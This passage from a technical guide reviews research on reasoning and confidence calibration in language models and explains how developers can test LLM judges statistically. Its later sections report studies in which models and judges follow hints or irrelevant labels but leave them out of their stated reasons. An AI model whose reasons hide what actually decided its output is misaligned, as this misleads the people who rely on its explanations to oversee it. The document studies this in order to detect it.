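The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the alternatives. The edited Denmark trace also lost phrases such as "I'm not 100% sure", and expressions of doubt had their own effect. Without expressions of doubt, the model reported either 95% or 65% almost every time. These scores ranked answers well, because the 65% answers were mostly wrong, but they were too high overall. The traces with doubt or alternatives removed also lacked the reasoning about confidence, so on TriviaQA they should be compared with 0.063, not 0.042, though the loss is still large.

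Ordinary models can benefit from this kind of reasoning if the prompt includes examples of it. With three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces in the prompt, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. Two other models improved less. Because this was few-shot prompting, it doesn't show that "Let's think step by step" would have the same effect. The ordinary models' earlier results suggest that it would not. Making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their traces did not reliably improve calibration.

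### Easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested five models marketed as reasoning models and six chat models on six sets of questions. Averaging the published ECE figures within each group gives:

| Question set | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Logic puzzles from a law school test | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| True-or-false trivia | 0.10 | 0.12 |
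| Science questions | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Finished answers, half of them false | 0.15 | 0.20 |

LifeEval is designed to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. Some models may have memorized these tables, and 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies showed clear signs of this. But only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 replies did, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.040, so memorization can't explain the whole advantage.

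The gap on logic puzzles mostly reflects which models could solve them. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than 95% right and were well calibrated. The two Claude models in the reasoning group got 42% and 45% right, with ECEs of 0.39 and 0.33. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the chat group, got 97% right with an ECE of 0.04. It can also think before it answers, so the groups overlap, which may hide some of the effect of reasoning. The prompts asked all the models to reason on every set except the finished answers, so the study has no comparison with direct replies.

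Difficulty affected confidence in both groups. On LifeEval, the models' average confidence was 34.2% when they had to be right within a year, though the true probability was 9.6%. When they had to be right within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the true probability did. Researchers who use hard questions will therefore tend to find overconfidence, and those who use easy ones may find underconfidence, whatever effect reasoning has.

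The test using finished answers was the closest to ordinary self-evaluation. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own earlier reply and asked only for a confidence figure. About 52% of the answers were right. OpenAI's o3 reported an average confidence of 53.8%, with an ECE of 0.02, while Claude Sonnet 4 reported 95.7%, with an ECE of 0.45. A label such as "reasoning model" is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave on this task.

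### Questions with several solutions

Some questions ask for every possible solution, and a model can list only correct solutions yet miss most of them. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built two such tests in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*. In one, the model must list all the course timetables that satisfy certain constraints. In the other, it must find every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target.

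The researchers gave three ordinary models a zero-shot instruction to work step by step and compared them with three reasoning models. Each model wrote its solutions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Expected calibration error (ECE) measured the gap between that confidence and the share of all correct solutions the model had found. On the timetables, ECE was above 78% for all three ordinary models. It was lower for the reasoning models, at under 10% for OpenAI's o4-mini but still above 56% for the two open models.

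Under this strict standard, a model that finds two of ten solutions and is certain of both has a gap of 80 points, even though its confidence would be justified if it took the question to be about those two. A developer who needs a complete list should therefore ask the model how likely the list is to be complete. Ordinary models were badly overconfident with step-by-step prompting, but the experiment has no condition without reasoning, so it cannot show whether the prompting caused the overconfidence.

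Further exploration helped here too. The ordinary models found more solutions when the researchers added "Wait, there may be other solutions" after the first answer, though their overconfidence fell only slightly. Among reasoning models, longer traces were associated with lower confidence. Combining the answers from 32 runs of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, and weighting each solution by how often it appeared, raised the share of timetables found from 10.0% to 49.6% and lowered ECE from 77.2% to 64.3%. This took a great deal of compute, and confidence was still far too high.

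### Longer thinking budgets

Many reasoning models have a setting that limits how many tokens they can spend on thinking. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied this limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. The model predicted how much confidence experts had placed in a scientific statement, rather than rating its confidence in its own answers. "Overconfidence" here therefore means that the model predicted higher expert confidence than the experts had expressed.

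For each of 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, the model had to choose low, medium, high or very high confidence.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Labels predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7 |
| 64–192 (best result) | 45.0 |
| 768 (worst result) | 35.7 |
| 24,576 | 41.7 |

At best, thinking improved the result by only ten statements, while overestimation of the experts' confidence grew from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, classifying how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, overestimation grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens, and accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as thinking was enabled.

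These results give reason to doubt that more thinking produces better judgements of uncertainty. They are weaker evidence that confidence keeps getting worse as the budget grows, since both increases occurred below 400 tokens and accuracy on the climate statements later recovered. They also provide little evidence about whether the model can detect errors in its own answers.

Lacombe and colleagues attribute the poor results to missing evidence. With a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. This may exaggerate the benefit of search, because the confidence label appears directly after each statement in the IPCC reports, and the model could have just looked it up. But their explanation is still plausible, because reasoning can't supply evidence the model doesn't have.

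### Training confidence before and after reasoning

In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues of Cohere Labs trained models to state their confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. Each figure had its own target. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds on six. The target for the first figure is 6/8 = 0.75 on all eight attempts. The target for the second is 1 on the six successful attempts and 0 on the other two. The model earns more reward the closer each figure is to its target, and also earns reward for right answers and for following the format:

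reward = answer right (0 or 1) + format valid (0 or 1) + [1 − (first figure − success rate)²] + [1 − (second figure − answer right)²]

Without the reward for right answers, a model could score well on confidence by giving wrong answers and reporting 0% confidence in them.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, then tested the second figure on new mathematics problems, GPQA science questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of very difficult factual questions. These are the ECE figures for the smaller model:

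| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| Right answers rewarded | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| Best of four methods with one confidence figure | 0.059 | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.464 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |

Rewarding only right answers worsened ECE on all four tests for both the smaller and the larger model. In seven of those eight cases, it also made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. Training a model to solve problems therefore doesn't by itself teach it to report confidence well, even when it already reasons before answering.

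CALIBER did better on calibration than on ranking. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.809, while one of the methods with a single figure reached 0.840. For the larger model, its advantage in calibration on mathematics was negligible, at 0.022 against 0.023, although the method that scored 0.023 had an AUROC of 0.508 and so barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The mathematics results may look slightly too good for every method, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report. There is still much room for improvement on SimpleQA, where the smaller model got 5% of the answers right and its ECE of 0.296 means that its confidence was still far too high.

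The model revised its confidence modestly after reasoning. Outside mathematics, the smaller model's second confidence rating averaged 4.97 points higher than its first when the answer was right and 3.61 points lower when the answer was wrong.

To test whether matching the targets mattered, the researchers swapped them, training the first figure on the result of each attempt and the second on the overall success rate. In mathematics, the smaller model did slightly better with swapped targets (an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028). On the other three tests, the matched targets gave both models a lower ECE, often by a large margin. The two versions also differed in their early training, so the targets may not account for the whole gap.

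### Why the results conflict

The studies conflict partly because they measure confidence differently. Fu and colleagues measured the probability of an answer letter after reasoning that had usually named that letter, so high probabilities were to be expected. Yoon and colleagues asked for a judgement in words, which can still reflect doubts raised earlier in the reasoning. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning did not consistently improve stated confidence in ordinary models either.

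The kind of reasoning probably matters more. An ordinary model asked to think step by step tends to argue for one answer, which supports high confidence however the developer reads it. If the trace considers other answers, the model can weigh them against its choice. The edited traces, the few-shot examples and the tests with several solutions all support this explanation. The strongest evidence for reasoning before stating confidence therefore applies to reasoning models, and little evidence suggests that adding "Let's think step by step" to an ordinary model's prompt will improve its confidence figure.

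How much reasoning can help also depends on the task, as it does when a model gives verdicts. Differences in difficulty further complicate comparisons, because a model that rarely reports confidence below 55% will look well calibrated on questions it usually gets right and badly overconfident on questions it usually gets wrong.

Differences between models remain. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B moved in opposite directions on the same MMLU questions, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were at opposite extremes on the same finished answers. None of these experiments varied the model, the kind of reasoning and the confidence measure together on one set of questions, so they can't show how much each contributes. Most of the models are also at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently, particularly if their developers rewarded accurate confidence as well as right answers.

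## Testing whether reasoning helps on a given task

Reasoning helps some judges on some tasks, so a developer can't rely on published results to decide whether to use it. A test on the developer's own cases is more informative, and a few hundred outputs already labeled as correct or incorrect are enough to start.

### Building the test set

A program or a careful person should be able to mark each output right or wrong. To test self-evaluation, the developer should use outputs from the model that will judge them and keep its natural errors, since planted errors may be easier to spot. With 100 right and 100 wrong outputs, a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

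Each output should answer a different question if possible. A judge tends to be similarly accurate on outputs that share a question, so 200 outputs from 50 questions give less information than 200 outputs from 200 questions. If some outputs must share a question, the analysis should treat them as a group. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, resampled whole consultations for this reason.

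The developer should also set aside about 50 other outputs for drafting the prompts, because a rubric written by someone looking at the test answers will seem better than it is.

### Four ways to run the judge

| Condition | What the judge does | Calls for 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Gives only a verdict | 200 |
| One trace | Reasons, then gives a verdict | 200 |
| Several traces | Reasons five times, and the developer averages the verdicts | 1,000 |
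| Direct with help | Gives only a verdict, with a rubric or reference answer in the prompt | 200 |

The first of the five traces can also serve as the single trace, which brings the total to 1,400 calls. If the developer can't turn a model's reasoning off, its lowest effort setting is the closest substitute for the direct condition.

The prompts should otherwise be identical. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Asking for the verdict alone changed the outcome on 41.6% of prompts and raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. But the verdict-only prompt also left out the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not account for the whole change.

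A judge that compares pairs should see each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. When one response is known to be better, the developer should score the two verdicts separately instead of recording a tie whenever they disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the tie rule on pairs with a clear winner, and it lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

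### What to record

- **Accuracy on right and wrong outputs.** Record the share of right outputs the judge accepts and the share of wrong outputs it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls these sensitivity and specificity.
- **Calibration.** The Brier score is more practical than ECE here, because ten bins would hold only about 20 outputs each. If 90% of outputs in real use are right, give the right outputs nine times the weight of the wrong ones.
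- **Consistency.** Record how often the verdict stays the same when the developer reruns the prompt or swaps the order of a pair.
- **Cost.** Count all output tokens, including hidden reasoning, along with response times and unreadable replies.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the direct judge is right on 140 of 200 outputs and the reasoning judge on 150. Reasoning fixes 26 verdicts and spoils 16:

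| Outputs | Direct judge correct | Reasoning judge correct | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 right | 92 | 85 | 4 | 11 |
| 100 wrong | 48 | 65 | 22 | 5 |
| All 200 | 140 | 150 | 26 | 16 |

McNemar's test uses only the 42 outputs on which exactly one of the judges was correct. If reasoning made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be equally likely to be a fix or a spoiled verdict, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the split is from even:

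z = (fixed − spoiled) ÷ √(fixed + spoiled) = (26 − 16) ÷ √42 = 1.54

This gives a p-value of about 0.12, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. An exact calculation, which is better for small counts, gives about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about −1 to +11 points. Reasoning may well help, but these results are also compatible with no gain or a slight loss.

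The separate rows for right and wrong outputs show a clearer effect. On wrong outputs, reasoning fixed 22 verdicts and made 5 correct ones wrong (z = 3.27, p ≈ 0.001). On right outputs, it made more verdicts wrong than it fixed, though that difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.07). The reasoning judge is better at catching errors, but it may also reject more good answers. At these acceptance rates, it would be more accurate overall only if fewer than about 71% of the outputs in real use were right.

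A test with four conditions compares three of them with the direct judge, so at least one difference is more likely to look significant by chance than in a single comparison. Holm's method, a common correction, requires the smallest of the three p-values to be below 0.017 instead of 0.05.

### How many outputs would settle it

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items a paired comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, it becomes:

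outputs needed = 7.85 × (share of verdicts changed − gain²) ÷ gain²

In the worked example, reasoning changed 42 of 200 verdicts, or 21%, and the gain was 0.05:

7.85 × (0.21 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 650

With the same share of changed verdicts, detecting a 10-point gain would take about 160 outputs, and detecting a 2-point gain would take about 4,100. If the proportions in the example held exactly, the p-value would drop below 0.05 at about 325 outputs, but a test of that size would still miss a real 5-point gain about half the time.

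Both judges should evaluate the same outputs, because the same comparison would need about 1,250 outputs per judge if each had its own set. The developer should also fix the number of outputs in advance, because checking after each batch and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produces too many false positives.

Soumik's study tested this on 400 pairs of responses that people had also compared. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 for step-by-step analysis before its verdict corrected 62 verdicts and made 33 others wrong, raising its agreement with people from 58.0% to 65.2% (p = 0.004). The basic prompt also asked for some reasoning, so the result shows the effect of asking for more. The other four judge models gained 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no gain.

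Soumik estimates that 400 pairs are enough to detect a gain of 4 to 5 points, but that estimate assumes only 40 to 50 verdicts change. Claude changed 95 verdicts, and with that number Kotawala's formula gives a smallest detectable gain of almost 7 points.

Claude improved overall with the step-by-step analysis, but it missed most of the ties. People had called 97 of the pairs ties. Claude declared 98 ties with the basic prompt but only 14 after the analysis, so it then got at least 83 of the 97 wrong. A developer who needs to know when two responses are equally good might prefer the basic prompt.

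### When identical runs disagree

Yorke reran each prompt at temperature zero with a fixed version of GPT-4.1, and some verdicts still changed. The outcome changed on 17.7% to 21.2% of the comparisons when the judge reasoned first, and on 2.0% to 7.0% when it gave only a verdict. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score with the default prompt moved by only about a point. The judge was more consistent without reasoning, but Yorke had no correct answers to test whether it was also more accurate.

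Other judges are more consistent. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of 774 cases.

Some of the 42 changed verdicts in the worked example might therefore have changed on a rerun anyway. If the judges are equally accurate, such changes are as likely to look like fixes as like new errors, but they make a real difference harder to detect. Repeating each condition and averaging the results reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 problems. Two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to count as significantly different if the analysis ignores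 that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

When the judge runs several times on each output, the developer scores each output by the share of runs in which the judge was right, then uses a paired t-test instead of McNemar's test. With five runs on each of 200 outputs, the sample size is still 200, not 1,000. If the judge is right on three of five runs, the output's average score is 0.6, which estimates how well a single run would do. A majority vote would score the same output as fully right, and belongs in the condition with several traces.

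Five traces may be too few for close decisions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 closely matched pairs. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50.

### What the written reasons are good for

A judge's reasons often contain checkable claims, such as a calculation or a quotation from the answer. If the judge rejects an answer because 7 × 4 is 28, a person can check the multiplication without knowing what produced the verdict. Reasons can also reveal problems with the prompt. In the worked example, the developer should read the reasons for the 16 spoiled verdicts, which might show that the judge misread a criterion or penalized answers for being brief.

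A judge can reach the same verdict repeatedly but give different reasons each time. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had judges check whether text written for human resources departments followed its instructions. Repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but on instructions that involved counting, the reasons agreed as little as 19% of the time because the judge reported different numbers. The measure was strict, since it treated 155 and 156 words as different reasons even if both were within the limit. Even so, Shergadwala's advice to use ordinary code for anything it can check, such as a word count, is sensible.

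### Whether the reasons show what decided the verdict

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing cues that pointed to a particular answer. The models often followed the cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found the same problem in reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

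*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its visible answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. A developer who sees only the answer will therefore miss most of these acknowledgments.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a similar test on judges. Six models compared pairs of factual answers or short stories with invented labels, such as "written recently (in 2025)" for one response and "written a long time ago (in 1950)" for the other. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how much the share of verdicts for the first response changed. These are some of the results:

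| Judge | Labels | Material | Change in verdicts (points) | Reasons mentioning the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New or old | Factual answers | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | New or old | Factual answers | 32 | 57 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old | Stories | 71 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Male or female author | Factual answers | 2 | 0 |

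Claude never mentioned the dates in its reasons, even though they had a very large effect on its verdicts. Qwen often mentioned them when judging factual answers, but they still influenced its verdicts. But the judges gave their reasons after the verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge that reasons first would be more likely to report what influenced it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text of a reasoning trace shows which steps matter. They had Qwen3 models complete their own solutions to mathematics problems 50 times from every step. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution, two steps in which the model wondered whether it had made a mistake looked equally important, but one had no effect and the other raised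 the probability from about 52% to 94%.

In the main test, 1.8% of the steps were consequential. Models identified these steps from the text better than chance, but the best scored only about a ninth of the estimated maximum. Models trained for the task reached roughly half the maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but 10% to 20% of it on solutions with right answers.

These were mathematical solutions by small models, not reasons for a judge's verdict. A logically necessary step may also have no measured effect, because a capable model would have gone on to write it anyway. But in one of Du and colleagues' experiments, which is closer to judging, a small reasoning model had to decide whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not, the share of verdicts in the writer's favor rose from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at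 least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, so the suggestion had usually settled the verdict before the reasoning began.

Some written reasons may still be accurate despite this evidence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Du and colleagues also cite findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A model's reasons are therefore likely to be more informative when it does a long calculation than when it judges which of two stories is better.

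### Changing one irrelevant feature

A developer can test for hidden influences by changing something that should not affect the verdict and nothing else. For example, the developer could write two versions of the judge's prompt for each of 100 outputs, one with the line "Most reviewers marked this answer right" and the other with "Most reviewers marked this answer wrong". Both versions should include an instruction to judge only the answer, because otherwise following the majority could be reasonable.

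Suppose the verdict differs between the two versions for 18 outputs, following the stated majority in 16 and going against it in 2. Random changes would be about equally common in both directions, so McNemar's test applies again and gives z = 14 ÷ √18 = 3.30, with a p-value of about 0.001. The line probably caused about 14 of the changes, since 2 random changes against the majority suggest about 2 toward it.

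The developer should then read the reasons for the 16 verdicts that followed the majority. If only 3 mention the reviewers, the other 13 leave out something that affected the verdict. Reasons that mention the reviewers are more candid, but the judge still isn't following its instructions. If the verdicts don't change, the developer has evidence that this feature doesn't affect them, but not that other features don't.

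Order, length and formatting biases need separate tests because reasoning can reduce one and increase another. In Soumik's study, step-by-step analysis weakened Claude Sonnet 4's preference for text with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose. The gap between the shares of verdicts for and against formatted text fell from 68 to 49 percentage points. But GPT-4o, which had shown almost no preference between padded and unpadded answers, favored padded ones by 26 points with step-by-step analysis.

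Making the judge collect evidence before scoring may help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) padded one of two equivalent summaries, which moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded one. The shift was 9% to 14% when the prompt listed four criteria, and at most 2% when the judge had to write notes with quotations, then score only from those notes. The five judges were small models, and the researchers gave no confidence intervals, so a developer should check whether this works on a larger judge.

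### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all scores are at the extremes | Reasoning has sharpened the verdict | Average several traces |
| The pass rate rises, but the judge catches fewer wrong outputs | Plausible reasoning is leading the judge to accept errors | Have the judge solve the problem separately, or add a reference answer |
| The reasons add criteria that are not in the prompt | The judge is applying its own standard | State what counts and what to ignore |
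| Verdicts flip when the order changes | The judge is responding to position | Use both orders and send disagreements to a person |
| Verdicts follow a label that the reasons don't mention | The reasons are incomplete | Remove the label from the prompt |
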